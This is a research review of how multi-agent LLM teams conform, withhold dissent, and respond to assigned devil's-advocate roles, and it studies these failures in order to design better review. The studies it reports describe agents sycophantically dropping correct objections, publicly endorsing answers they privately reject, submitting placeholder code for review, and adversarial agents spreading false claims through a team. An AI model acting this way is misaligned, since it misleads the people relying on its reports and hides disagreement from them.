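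Pantiukhin and colleagues showed that the system could complete whole research workflows, including studies of ocean dynamics and regional extremes. Their main results don't include a comparison between the mixed panel and reviewers from the worker's own model family, so they can't show how much the other families contributed. The program checks and the printed figures could also explain why the system avoided some errors.

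The demonstrations exposed failures in the review process. Sometimes the work got worse because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to defer to whoever is addressing it. In other cases, the worker submitted placeholder code for review, or a reviewer's request for revision went unresolved.

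## Why do agents drop correct objections?

Suppose the writing agent in the research team notices that the file has as many rows after deduplication as before. It may say nothing because every teammate describes the data as clean. It may raise the point, read three assurances that the duplicates are gone, and come to agree. Or it may keep objecting while the others carry on. Asking agents to voice disagreement helps only if they have correct objections that would otherwise go unsaid, be dropped or be ignored.

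Most of the experiments below record each agent's answer in every round, so they show how agents adopt and abandon a wrong answer. But they use self-contained questions and mostly short discussions, not long projects.

### Measuring conformity

A simple way to measure conformity is to count how often agents switch to the majority's answer. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) had seven models from seven developers judge whether programs were correct, first alone and then after reading each other's verdicts and reasons. After the first exchange, 96.3% of the changed verdicts moved towards the majority verdict that the judge had seen. One judge had found a real bug but withdrew its objection because "the majority of reviewers" had approved the program.

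Such counts overstate the influence of peers. The judges changed about as many verdicts when Shu asked them to look again carefully without showing them anyone else's opinion. When Shu showed them random verdicts, 89.5% of the changes followed the random majority. A general drift towards "correct" would have produced much the same result, because 82% of the random verdicts were "correct", and so were about 99% of the majorities. In a cleaner test, peers push a particular wrong answer that the agent would not have reached by itself.

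Agents also differ in how readily they change their answers. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it, though the rate varied widely between models and question sets. In the two-member discussions in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), members changed their answer in only 4% to 5% of turn-to-turn comparisons. When a member expressed strong agreement with its peer's objection, it always switched its answer if both came from the same model family, but only 55% of the time if the families differed.

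An agent's written reasons for changing its answer are a poor guide to why it changed. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) examined debates among three agents running on Qwen3.5-9B. In 65.4% of the answer changes, the model already favoured its new answer after reading the peers' messages and before writing any reasoning, compared with 22.3% when agents reflected alone. A good argument could still have persuaded the model as it read, but the explanation it wrote afterwards often came too late to have caused the change.

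### How often does a wrong majority give way?

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used logic puzzles in which every character is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. The agents, usually three, first assigned a role to every character. They then discussed the characters one by one and could revise each character's role after discussing it.

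Agents that began a discussion in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Agents that began in a wrong majority did so in 34.4% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5-mini, and 3.6% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one of its teams. These wrong-majority figures include cases in which no teammate had the right answer, so they don't measure how often a correct objection failed. They do show that an agent with a correct objection is unlikely to change the answers of weak teammates.

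Teams rarely reversed a wrong majority, but Wu and colleagues found that these reversals contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change, especially in larger puzzles. This is partly because reversing a wrong majority usually changes the team's vote from wrong to right, whereas a correct agent that stays correct doesn't change the vote.

Teams also got about 8.5 percentage points more roles right when they began without a clear majority, after adjustment for factors such as puzzle size and initial accuracy. Wu and colleagues conclude that some early disagreement helps. However, a supervisor model such as GPT-5 settled any ties left at the end, and the gain may have come from that model being better at the puzzles than the agents.

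### A threshold for withheld dissent

When can a few correct agents win over a team that is mostly wrong? Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, answer this with a simple model. Each agent has a private answer and makes a public statement, either of which can be right or wrong. In every round, it compares its private answer with the majority among its teammates' latest statements. Four rates govern what it does:

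- The withholding rate *c* is the chance that an agent which disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- The internalisation rate *a* is the chance that an agent which has done so also adopts that answer privately.
- The reconsideration rate ρ sets how readily an agent that states its own answer reconsiders when others disagree. Its chance of reconsidering is ρ times the share of visible statements that contradict it.
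- The correction rate *r* is the chance that reconsidering leads to the right answer.

Imagine that nearly everyone is wrong and one agent is right. If it states its answer, it faces unanimous disagreement and ends up wrong with probability ρ(1 − r). Its statement also prompts teammates to reconsider, which converts ρr of them on average. The net gain in correct agents is

γ = ρr − ρ(1 − r) = ρ(2r − 1)

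If the agent withholds its answer instead, it converts nobody and adopts the wrong answer with probability *a*. The correct minority therefore grows when (1 − c)γ is greater than c·a, which means when *c* is below

c* = γ / (γ + a)

If a = 0.5, ρ = 1 and r = 0.8, then γ is 0.6 and c* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. When agents withhold dissent 30% of the time, open disagreement adds 0.42 correct agents for each existing one and internalisation removes 0.15, so the correct minority grows. At 70% withholding, the gain is 0.18 and the loss is 0.35, so the minority dies out. Halving internalisation to 0.25 would raise c* to 0.71. If reconsideration is no better than chance (r = 0.5), γ is zero and open disagreement produces no net gain in correct agents.

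Below c*, even a small correct minority can overturn a wrong majority, but above it the team reaches the right answer only if enough members start out right. The formula describes average behaviour in a large team and applies only when agents see at least three teammates. An agent that sees only one teammate would treat a single correct statement as the majority.

### Estimating the rates from conversation logs

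In every round, Mansuri and colleagues recorded a public answer from each agent, which went to the team, and a private answer to a separate query that assured the agent nobody would see its reply. An agent had an opportunity to dissent if its previous private answer differed from the majority answer it now saw. The researchers estimated *c* as the share of these opportunities in which the agent publicly stated the majority's answer, and *a* as the share of those cases in which its new private answer also matched the majority. To estimate γ, they compared how often agents facing disagreement moved from wrong to right and from right to wrong, adjusting for how much disagreement the agents saw. A Bayesian model then gave a range of plausible values for each rate and for the distance between *c* and c*.

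The estimate of *c* includes more than agents that stay silent about an objection. It also counts an agent as withholding if it reads new evidence, changes its mind and says so, because its earlier private answer opposed the majority. For models that reason before they answer, the visible evidence and the agent's new private answer both supported the majority in most of the rounds counted as withholding, so those agents had mostly changed their answer rather than hidden it.

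### Two interventions

In their main experiment, Mansuri and colleagues asked teams of five agents to choose the stronger of two job candidates. A briefing that everyone read favoured the weaker candidate, but the agents' private notes, once pooled, favoured the stronger. Between zero and three agents had enough notes to identify the stronger candidate on their own. In each of three rounds, every agent made a public recommendation and could share one note. The researchers tested nine models and measured how much better teams chose after discussion than by a vote on their first answers.

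Some teams were told to state their honest answer even if it contradicted everyone else, some were told to value agreement and defer to the emerging consensus, and some were told neither. Withholding was lowest with the honesty instruction and highest with the instruction to value agreement. The further withholding rose above a team's own threshold, c*, the less discussion helped. The same pattern appeared on two other benchmarks but was unclear on a third, MuSiQue, where c* was zero in every setting and teams still gained from discussion. The threshold therefore helps rank teams by how much they gain from discussion, but it doesn't reliably separate those that gain from those that don't. The model doesn't account for teams that recover because an agent shares a decisive piece of evidence.

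A second experiment directly controlled whether agents withheld their private answers. In tests with four models, a program replaced each agent's public answer with the visible majority's, which removed nearly all the benefit of discussion. When the program published each agent's private answer instead, only GPT-4o-mini's teams improved. The other three models' public and private answers already matched, so their teams had no hidden disagreement, and an instruction to speak up can't do much for them.

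Switching off reasoning increased the gain from discussion in all six models tested, although one model's reasoning could only be turned down to its lowest setting. The change had no consistent effect on withholding. With reasoning on, agents privately adopted the majority's answer at least as often as with it off, and they corrected fewer errors. Reasoning models also tended to share notes that supported their own choice and leave out notes that pointed to the right choice. GPT-4o-mini shared more of the decisive evidence than they did and gained more from discussion, although it used that evidence less well.

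The task only required agents to count a few findings, so they lost little by answering without reasoning. On harder tasks, switching reasoning off could hurt individual answers more than it helps the discussion, so this isn't a good reason to switch it off in general.

### When the hidden answer is the false one

Agents sometimes hide a correct view behind public agreement, but *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found mostly the reverse when some team members kept repeating a false claim. In the experiment, ten agents running on the same model discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. Either one or three of them argued for the same wrong answer throughout, and the researchers privately asked the others for their answers after every round.

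The share of ordinary agents that finished with the false answer was 0.6% without an attacker, 44.8% with one attacker and 60.5% with three. This is direct evidence that a shared false belief can spread through ordinary messages. In the study of six agent frameworks described earlier, a bare false claim in one message usually reached few final outputs, so persistent repetition may account for much of the difference between the two results.

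With three attackers, the ordinary agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns after hearing the claim, but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. Someone reading only the team's conversation would have missed most of the false answers. The private answers were not just summaries of the discussion, since the share giving the false answer fell only from 58.8% to 53.1% when Huang and colleagues asked agents specifically for their own view at the end.

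Agents that still held the true answer rejected the false claim in only 61.9% of their turns. In the rest, they mostly ignored it or hedged. Agents were also more likely to adopt the claim when more of the others held it. An agent that had not yet adopted it had a 9% chance of doing so in a round when no other ordinary agent held it, and a 66% chance when five or more did.

Agents often endorsed a false claim publicly before they accepted it privately. Among agents that held the true answer and spoke first in a round, 27.8% of those that endorsed the false claim held the false answer by the end of the round, compared with 1.8% of those that rejected it. This doesn't prove that endorsing the claim changed their answer, because the agents that endorsed it may already have been wavering.

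Answering correctly at first did surprisingly little to keep agents from giving in to pressure. Tencent's HY3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B each initially answered 85% of the questions in one set correctly. When three attackers pressured them, HY3 gave up 25% of its correct answers and GPT-OSS-120B gave up 80%.

### Silent dissent

Models compose even their private answers after reading the discussion. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) looked inside the models instead. It used questions that take two steps to answer, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands?" The right answer depends on the intermediate step, Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions.

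Ni and Zou first had the agent answer alone and kept only the questions it got right. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, taken from another fact (Rome, for example), and the agent answered again. At that point, Ni and Zou examined the model's internal activations with a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words a model is disposed to produce at an intermediate stage of its processing. The score is how often the premise ranked among the top 100 candidate words, minus the rate for an unrelated control. A score of 0 means the two rates were equal.

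They also varied whether the agent could see its own first answer. In one version, the words "answer submitted" replaced it. In another, the agent had given no earlier answer in the conversation. The premise scores below cover only agents that gave way.

| Model | Gave way, first answer visible (%) | Gave way, first answer hidden (%) | Gave way, no first answer (%) | Premise score, visible | Premise score, hidden |
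|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | 89 | 62 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39 | 73 | 77 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25 | 36 | 43 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 71 | 60 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Models that gave their peers' answer often still represented the premise of their original answer. This was true of all four models when the first answer was hidden, so a model can work out the premise again from the question while giving an answer that doesn't follow from it.

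Ni and Zou caution that representing a premise is not the same as believing it, because the model may compute "Spain" without using it. When they artificially strengthened the premise's signal, the original answer returned in up to 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for a control word. The same intervention had no effect in Gemma or Llama. A low score is also ambiguous, because scores fell sharply when a coordinator simply ordered agents to give a certain answer. In the first round of free debates among copies of each model, votes based on answers read from internal signals were no more accurate than votes based on stated answers.

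The effect of hiding the first answer is less certain than the main finding because Ni and Zou did not plan that comparison in advance. Qwen3.5-4B was far more resistant to its peers when its own answer was visible, but Llama gave way more often when its answer was visible than when it was hidden. Llama also ran in a chat format that presented the peers' statements as a user's message, though this alone doesn't explain why hiding its answer helped.

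### Preserving the disagreement

A simple precaution is to collect every agent's answer before any discussion. In Shu's experiment, the judges' first majority was wrong on 24 of 291 programs, but 16 of these votes were split, which would have marked the programs for checking. After three rounds of discussion, the majority was wrong on 22 programs, and all 22 votes were unanimous. Shu also replaced one judge's vote with the result of a partial software test to see whether outside evidence could still change the verdict. This could correct two verdicts before discussion and none after.

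The gain was small, and the 291 programs were easier than average because Shu had to drop any program on which a judge gave an unreadable verdict. Most of the disagreement also disappeared on the second look without peers. A team would therefore need to save the first answers, because delaying the discussion while agents reconsider alone would not preserve them.

Keeping each agent's first answer in its view takes almost no effort, and Ni and Zou's results support it for three of four models. But a visible first answer might also make an agent stick to a mistake, which their experiment can't measure because all their agents started out right. Developers would have to test both effects on the model they intend to use.

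Mansuri and colleagues' honesty instruction is a more direct test of asking agents to state disagreement, an approach that is most promising for models whose public and private answers differ. Timing probably matters too. In Huang and colleagues' discussions, about 80% of the eventual private conversions to the false answer had happened by the fourth round, so a later request for candour might mainly bring out that answer. Prompting agents to correct a false claim early might protect the group, but this remains untested. Such a prompt asks agents only for objections they already have, whereas an agent assigned to dissent must object even if it agrees.

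## Does telling an agent to disagree reduce false agreement?

An agent assigned to dissent can object even when no agent has noticed an error. If the research team's review agent has instructions to attack every finding, it will question the claim that the duplicates are gone even if it believes it, and a teammate may then check the row counts. The role helps only if the agent keeps objecting and its objections lead teammates to give up wrong answers more often than right ones.

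The experiments on language models measure expressed disagreement, changed answers or final accuracy. None tests whether an assigned dissenter stops a false claim from spreading through a working team.

### Devil's advocates in human groups

In a 1986 laboratory study, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared three ways for a group to make a strategic decision. In devil's advocacy, some members attack a proposal. In dialectical inquiry, some members build a rival proposal on opposing assumptions, and the group debates both. In the consensus method, members discuss the question until they agree. The first two methods led to better recommendations than consensus, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their groups' decisions more readily.

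Schwenk's meta-analysis of such experiments (1990) found that devil's advocacy worked better than relying on an expert's unchallenged recommendation. That comparison shows that adding criticism helps, but it doesn't show whether assigning the criticism as a role does. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that role-played dissent stimulated less original thought than dissent from someone who held the view.

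The role is also hard for people to play. Han and Martelaro (2026) recount in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* that people tend to argue weakly for points they don't believe, and that colleagues may dislike or isolate someone who constantly opposes them.

The social penalty for dissent should not carry over to software agents, which have no standing in a group to lose. The greater satisfaction of consensus groups doesn't matter for agents either. Assigned dissenters could still argue weakly, because a model's training may conflict with the side it has to take. Other agents may also discount an objection if they know it was assigned, but a developer can avoid this by keeping the role secret from them. Even the findings that carry over are about the quality of recommendations and the originality of ideas, rather than how often a group abandons a false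 factual claim.

### Opposition on demand

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* includes a test of assigned dissent in which the listener didn't know the dissent was assigned. Pairs of agents running on GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, three models from different developers, first debated 50 opinion questions from international surveys. The study then returned to selected points in these debates and privately instructed the next speaker, the challenger, to oppose the central conclusion of its partner's last message. The partner replied without any special instruction. The table compares 300 of these cases with how the same debates originally continued.

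| Share of replies (%) | Original debate | Forced opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger strongly agrees with partner | 52.3 | 0.0 |
| Partner strongly agrees with challenger | 50.0 | 6.3 |
| Partner leans towards disagreement | 25.7 | 76.0 |
| Partner changes its choice | 6.4 | 7.7 |

Forcing agents to disagree greatly changed their conversation but hardly affected their choices. The difference between 6.4% and 7.7% is about four cases, which could easily be due to chance.

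Forced opposition made Qwen endorse its reasons somewhat less firmly, but it kept its conclusion. On a scale from 1 to 7, Qwen rated its own earlier statement of its position 6.76 on average after neutral filler text, 6.26 after the partner's original reply, and 5.54 after forced opposition. Inkling's rating barely changed.

Opinion questions have no right answer, so keeping a choice isn't a mistake, and agents might respond more to opposition on a factual question that an argument could settle. Still, the test shows that a heated transcript is poor evidence that any agent has reconsidered. The results of the study's tone instructions also support this. When agents were told to seek common ground, 71% to 96% of replies expressed strong agreement, compared with 10% to 19% when they were told to stress-test each position. In pairs given the stress-test instruction, agents leaned towards disagreement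 in 43.7% of replies if their models came from different families, but in only 12.0% if both ran on the same model. Both kinds of pair rarely changed their choices, and did so at about the same rate.

Disagreement on demand also loses its value as a warning. By Bayes' rule, after an objection,

odds that the claim is wrong = odds before × (chance of objecting to a wrong claim) / (chance of objecting to a correct claim)

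If a reviewer objects to 60% of wrong claims and 20% of correct ones, an objection triples the odds that the claim is wrong. An agent that objects to everything is equally likely to object to wrong and correct claims, so its objection leaves those odds unchanged. Every challenger in the forced condition disagreed, so anything they contributed had to come from the content of their objections.

### The Catfish Agent

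The most favourable results for assigned dissent come from medicine. In *Silence is Not Consensus*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) added a dissenter to teams answering clinical questions. They called it the Catfish Agent, after the story that a catfish in a tank of sardines keeps them alive by keeping them moving.

A moderator agent first rates a case's difficulty as basic, intermediate or advanced. In a basic case, the moderator proposes a diagnosis and the Catfish Agent looks for gaps in the reasoning. In an intermediate case, several specialist agents discuss the diagnosis, and the Catfish Agent, which has its own specialty, challenges them when they seem to agree too easily. Its challenges range from mild questions to direct attacks, depending on how uncritically the others agree. In an advanced case, several teams work in turn, and the Catfish Agent chooses whichever specialty it thinks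 is missing. Team members must answer its challenges. The moderator makes the final decision at all three levels.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on nine sets of difficult medical questions. They report the following percentages of correct answers when every agent used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The averages in the last column are calculated from their scores.

| Method | MedQA | PubMedQA | Average of nine sets |
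|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 32 | 9 | 18.0 |
| One answer with step-by-step reasoning | 39 | 10 | 24.3 |
| Vote over several reasoned answers | 37 | 6 | 25.3 |
| Self-Refine (the model criticises and revises its own answer) | 41 | 13 | 26.9 |
| AFlow (an automatically designed workflow) | 48 | 18 | 28.9 |
| MedAgents (a medical team) | 43 | 15 | 20.0 |
| MDAgents (a medical team) | 36 | 11 | 16.1 |
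| Team with Catfish Agent | 50 | 37 | 32.8 |

Wang and colleagues took the other methods' scores from the benchmark's published results, and their system differs from MedAgents and MDAgents in more ways than having a dissenter. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the dissenter's effect.

The choice of questions favours any method that makes a team change its first answer. All nine sets are "hard" subsets, selected partly by how models had performed. PubMedQA questions have three possible answers (yes, no and maybe), so guessing would score about 33%. GPT-4o scored only 9%, which suggests that the set contains mostly questions on which models give a particular wrong answer. An agent that merely pushes the team off that answer would raise the score. The Catfish team's 37% is close to guessing, and without PubMedQA its average lead over AFlow shrinks from 3.9 points to 2.0. Because so few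 first answers were correct, these tests also provide little evidence of how often a dissenter would turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

An experiment that removed parts of the system gives better evidence. It used GPT-4o and the 100 MedQA questions.

| Version | Correct (%) | Intermediate cases without discussion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No Catfish Agent | 36 | 61.8 |
| Catfish Agent advises the moderator only | 39 | 51.5 |
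| Catfish Agent in the team only | 44 | 33.3 |
| Both, with a neutral tone | 45 | 23.3 |
| Both, with adjusted tone | 50 | 17.1 |

The full design added 14 points. If we treat the two runs as separate samples, the plausible range for this gain is from almost nothing to about 28 points. The smaller steps, such as the five points for tone, could easily be noise. The last column is weaker evidence, because an agent told to break silence will reduce silence whether or not it improves the diagnosis.

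Silent agreement, in which a team settles on an answer without discussing it, may not have been the main problem in earlier systems, although Wang and colleagues attribute many failures to it. In MedAgents, it occurred on 64% of all MedQA questions and in 61.9% of failures, so the team was slightly less likely to fail when it agreed silently than when it talked. In MDAgents, the shares were 61% and 68.1%, which fits Wang and colleagues' explanation better.

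### Would more calls have done as well?

The Catfish Agent adds model calls and rounds of review as well as dissent. Each intervention is another call to the model, after which the specialists reread their work and respond, and the moderator reconsiders. Wang and colleagues don't report a version with the same number of calls but no opposition. A fair control would replace each challenge with a neutral request to check the answer. In a control of this kind for the Qwen debates described earlier, agents that reread only their own answers gained as much accuracy as agents that read their peers' answers.

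Some indirect evidence suggests that extra attempts alone would not be enough. The vote over several reasoned answers averaged 25.3%, only one percentage point above a single reasoned answer. But the vote uses new answers to the same question, whereas the team revises earlier ones, and the comparison doesn't control for the number of calls.

*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) compared criticism with repeated attempts, though in a single model rather than a team. Its questions ask about cause and effect, and the answer suggested by correlation alone is always wrong. On 170 questions that GPT-4 Turbo had missed, naming the weaknesses in its causal reasoning led it to correct 64.1%. A simple expression of doubt corrected 52.9%, a vote over repeated answers 30.8%, and Self-Refine 14.8%. A model misled by a correlation will probably make the same mistake on the next attempt,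 so more attempts help less than an outside challenge does.

These results suggest that opposition can correct errors that resampling cannot, at least when the first answer is a systematic mistake. They don't show how much of the Catfish Agent's 14 points came from opposition, because even an expression of doubt with no argument corrected more than half of GPT-4 Turbo's errors.

### When the critic joins the other side

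Telling an agent to criticise doesn't guarantee that it will. *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) measured how well agents kept their roles in TRUST, a system that rates political statements. TRUST gives each statement to a critical, a balanced and a charitable advocate. In a separate test of the critical role, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash assessed 30 statements five times each, with access to a fact-check report. Mistral Large, a model from another developer, then classified each assessment as critical, balanced or charitable.

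Gemini also rated the factual quality of each statement from −2 to +2. The results were:

| Gemini's own rating of the facts | Assessments | Stayed critical (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (lowest) | 22 | 100 |
| −1 (selectively distorted) | 72 | 78 |
| 0 (opinion or unverifiable) | 2 | 0 |
| +1 (largely plausible) | 32 | 0 |
| +2 (verified) | 22 | 0 |

When Gemini considered a statement plausible or verified, it defended the statement despite being assigned as the critic. All 54 of those assessments counted as charitable.

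A critic that attacks only weak claims causes fewer false alarms than one that always objects, and its objections carry information. But Gemini made the ratings itself, so they aren't an independent measure of accuracy. If the critic shares the team's false belief, it will rate the claim as sound and drop its role. In the research team, a dissenter that accepts the data agent's report as fact might defend the cleaned dataset, even though the developer added the dissenter to challenge shared false beliefs.

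The direction of cause is also uncertain, because an agent that has drifted into defending a statement may then rate its facts more generously. How often an agent keeps its role also depends on the set-up. In runs of the full TRUST system, the critical advocate kept its role in 80% of 150 assessments, compared with 52% in the separate test.

Better prompts help only up to a point. The charitable advocate had the opposite difficulty, since it had to defend statements that the fact-check contradicted. Dietrich rewrote its instructions to ask for a statement's valid core even when the facts were against it. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised the share of assessments that stayed charitable from about zero to 51% for statements rated 0, but the share remained zero for statements rated −1. Mistral Large stayed charitable in 31% of assessments of statements rated −1, so the choice of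 model matters as well as the wording.

The forced-opposition test had no such drift, and every challenger disagreed. Its questions were about opinions, the agents had no fact-check that contradicted the instruction, and the instruction applied to only one reply. An agent can probably keep to an assigned side more easily when it knows of no fact that contradicts that side.

An agent assigned to dissent can also fail in that role before any discussion begins. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, had assemblies of agents draft constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. Each of the 40 sessions used one model for all the characters, and half included an adversary called the Hegemon. In two of the six model families, Mistral and Elephant, the Hegemon voted for every provision. Its opening proposals already read like those of the cooperative characters, so peer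 pressure can't explain the failure. At the other extreme, a Z-AI model playing the Hegemon voted against 93.9% of provisions.

Neither behaviour had a measurable effect on the finished texts. Constitutions drafted with and without a Hegemon covered the same themes in similar proportions, even in the families where the Hegemon objected often. The Hegemon had one vote in a majority system, so it could not block anything alone. A team can therefore contain an active opponent and still produce much the same result as a team without one. This doesn't show that the assemblies ignored good objections, because the comparison of themes might miss changes in wording and a constitution has no correct answer.

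One character, the Global Digital Rights Expert, did have an unusually large influence. It supplied 36% of the clauses that Ricaud and Galushko could trace to a character, compared with about 15% for most of the others. It spoke first in every session because the program loaded the characters alphabetically, and Ricaud and Galushko attribute its influence to speaking first. Its expertise may also have suited the task, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations because the character never spoke later. If speaking order is the reason, an objection might have more effect at the start of a discussion than after others have made their proposals.

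### Objections with nothing new in them

If the review agent has seen only the data agent's report, it can ask whether the duplicates are gone, and the data agent can answer that the script ran without errors. This exchange gives neither agent new evidence about the duplicates, but it may make the false claim look better tested.

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* proposes that opposition changed so few choices partly because all the agents answered from the same prompt and had similar knowledge, so a challenger rarely had anything to offer that its partner lacked. In one case, an agent changed its choice after its partner pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the agent's own reasoning had left out. The study suggests giving agents different information or tools but didn't test this.

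An objection can also appear to succeed without adding new information. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant may have a blood clot in the lung. The moderator first chose a CT scan of the lung arteries. The Catfish Agent objected that the radiation could harm the fetus, and the moderator switched to a V/Q scan (which compares air flow and blood flow in the lungs), the answer the benchmark counts as correct. The moderator's first answer had already mentioned radiation in pregnancy and decided against the V/Q scan, although Wang and colleagues describe that answer as an oversight. The objection changed how much weight the moderator gave to a known consideration. The same kind of pressure could have moved it away from a correct answer.

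Critics also find fewer flaws when they have less information. Chang and Geng had a judge model check GPT-4 Turbo's reasoning on 102 questions it had answered incorrectly, looking for one particular flaw, the use of a correlation to answer a question about cause. The judge reported the flaw in 36.3% of cases when it saw both the scenario and the reasoning, but in 13.7% when it saw only a diagram of the causal claims. An adversarial reviewer that reads only a teammate's summary is similarly limited.

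### Talking a teammate out of a correct answer

An agent that must object to everything will object to correct work too. The damage depends on how often the other agents give way. Let *p* be the share of answers that are correct before any objection, *g* the chance that an objection fixes a wrong answer, and *b* the chance that it overturns a correct one. Objecting to every answer improves accuracy only if

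(1 − p)g > p · b

The more accurate the team already is, the smaller *b* has to be.

In Chang and Geng's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 initially answered 96.3% of 1,360 causal questions correctly. Feedback that expressed doubt without giving a reason (they describe the prompt as "Are you sure?") led it to correct 24.5% of its errors but also to abandon 20% of correct answers. If these rates held across all 1,360 questions, GPT-5.2 would gain 0.9 percentage points and lose 19.3, so its accuracy would drop to about 78%.

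The 20% rate is only a rough guide. In a separate run, outcome-only feedback overturned 4 of 49 correct answers, or 8.2%. At that rate, accuracy would still fall by about seven points. The correction rates vary even more. For GPT-4 Turbo, feedback without reasons corrected 31.4% of errors in the main experiment, 52.9% in the comparison with repeated attempts, and 5.2% on a later version of the question set. Anyone planning to use such prompts would have to measure both rates on their own model and task.

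Models abandoned correct answers mostly because they were told they had been wrong. In a further experiment, Chang and Geng had a judge criticise the models' reasoning without knowing the correct answer. When the criticism didn't include the cue "you were incorrect", neither GPT-4 Turbo nor GPT-5.2 gave up a correct answer in about 300 tests, so the true rate is probably no higher than about 1%.

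Leaving out the cue also reduced corrections. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 90.5% of its errors in the main experiment, where the criticism drew on the benchmark's own explanation and said that the answer was wrong. When the criticism did neither, the model corrected 55.9%. If the two tests are comparable, criticizing every answer would still raise the accuracy of a model that starts at 87.5% by about seven percentage points, or six if the criticism overturned 1% of the correct answers.

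These figures come from a test that favours the critic, since every question contains the kind of error it looks for. In ordinary work, more of the answers it has to criticise would have no causal flaw, and it might invent one. Chang and Geng also report that criticism in an authoritative tone did more harm than good for GPT-3.5 and Gemini, so a weaker agent may need protection from a confident critic.

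### What makes an adversarial reviewer useful?

The most direct evidence supports telling the reviewer which failures to look for. Chang and Geng compared three kinds of feedback on wrong answers. The first named causal problems, such as an unexamined third factor that could influence both variables. The second matched the first in length and framing but used no causal vocabulary. The third only expressed doubt.

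| Feedback | GPT-4 Turbo, errors corrected (%) | GPT-5.2, errors corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Names causal problems | 58.7 | 69.9 |
| Same length, no causal terms | 52.8 | 74.5 |
| Doubt only | 5.2 | 52.6 |

Detailed criticism worked much better than bare doubt for both models. Naming the exact type of error helped GPT-4 Turbo by another six points. GPT-5.2 did worse with it, but that difference could be chance. A stronger model may need only a structured reason to recheck its answer. In the test without the correct answer or the cue, causal terms helped GPT-4 Turbo more, and it corrected 55.9% of its errors with them and 34.5% without.

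A checklist may help even without an opponent. Han and Martelaro randomly assigned 45 design students to reflect freely on a proposal, follow written steps for finding conflicts between the people it affected, or face an AI agent that raised such conflicts. The steps came from the agent's instructions. The students who used the steps and those who faced the agent both reported more reconsideration and made more improvements than those who reflected freely. The agent brought up more conflicting perspectives, and its group produced and discarded more ideas. These results suggest that part of a devil's advocate's benefit comes from the questions rather than the opposition, but with about 15 people per group and no correct answer, they are only tentative evidence about teams of software agents.

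In the research team, a reviewer with a checklist might check whether the row count changed, whether any column differs in every row, and whether two records match when that column is left out. These checks would expose the faulty script. A reviewer told only to be sceptical might complain about the sample size instead.

Requiring the reviewer to produce a counterexample would make its objections checkable. To dispute the claim that a dataset has no duplicates, for example, it would have to show two duplicate records. A reviewer can make a baseless doubt sound as persuasive as a justified one, but it can't show duplicates in a file that has none. The requirement should therefore reduce false alarms, which made up most of the reviewer objections in the study of second models described earlier.

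Neither Wang and colleagues nor Chang and Geng tested such a duty, so this argument rests on logic. The rule could also exclude valid objections, because a reviewer may suspect a real error without finding an example, and some faults, such as a badly chosen comparison group, have no single counterexample. A team could let the reviewer record such doubts as open questions but allow only objections with a counterexample to stop work.

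Finally, the agent that receives the objection has to be free to reject it. The closest evidence is Chang and Geng's results on the error cue, in which models kept their correct answers when the critic described a possible flaw and left the verdict to them. In the longer tests, the feedback also began by stating that the reviewer had no access to the correct answer, but Chang and Geng did not test the effect of this statement separately.

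A judge that is free to reject objections can also keep a mistake. In a failure that Wang and colleagues describe, the Catfish Agent proposed other diagnoses and challenged the reasoning, but the moderator kept its wrong answer. In the planted-error experiments, one of the reviewers couldn't reach the earlier agents. A judge therefore needs both the authority to reopen earlier work and evidence it can check, rather than only two agents' competing assurances. For example, if the review agent gives the lead agent the row numbers of a duplicated record, the lead agent can open the file and check them.

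## What does working out a result again from scratch catch?

When two agents disagree about a result, a team can settle the disagreement by working out the result again. This check proves less the more of the original work it reuses. If it reuses a faulty file, script or assumption, it will normally reproduce the error and appear to confirm the wrong result.

| Check | Errors it can expose | Errors it leaves in place |
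|---|---|---|
| Rereading the work | Contradictions and visibly faulty steps | Claims that are consistent but wrong |
| Rerunning the same code | Invented or miscopied numbers, results that vary by chance | Faults in the code or the data |
| Recomputing from saved inputs in a fresh run | Outdated intermediate files, undocumented manual steps | Faults in the method or the saved inputs |
| Reimplementing from a specification, without seeing the first answer | Coding mistakes, unstated choices | Faults in the specification or the data, mistakes that both programmers make |
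| Repeating the work on new data | Faults peculiar to the first dataset, chance findings | Faults in the method, or in a source that supplied both datasets |

Rereading and rerunning don't count as independent re-derivation, and recomputing usually doesn't either, because the agent already knows the first answer.

Most of these checks would miss the duplicates in the research team's data. The draft agrees with the tables, so rereading them together doesn't reveal the problem. Rerunning the analysis gives the same standard errors. Recomputing from the saved "cleaned" file does too, because that file still contains every record twice. A blind reimplementation of the analysis also misses the duplicates if it starts from that file.

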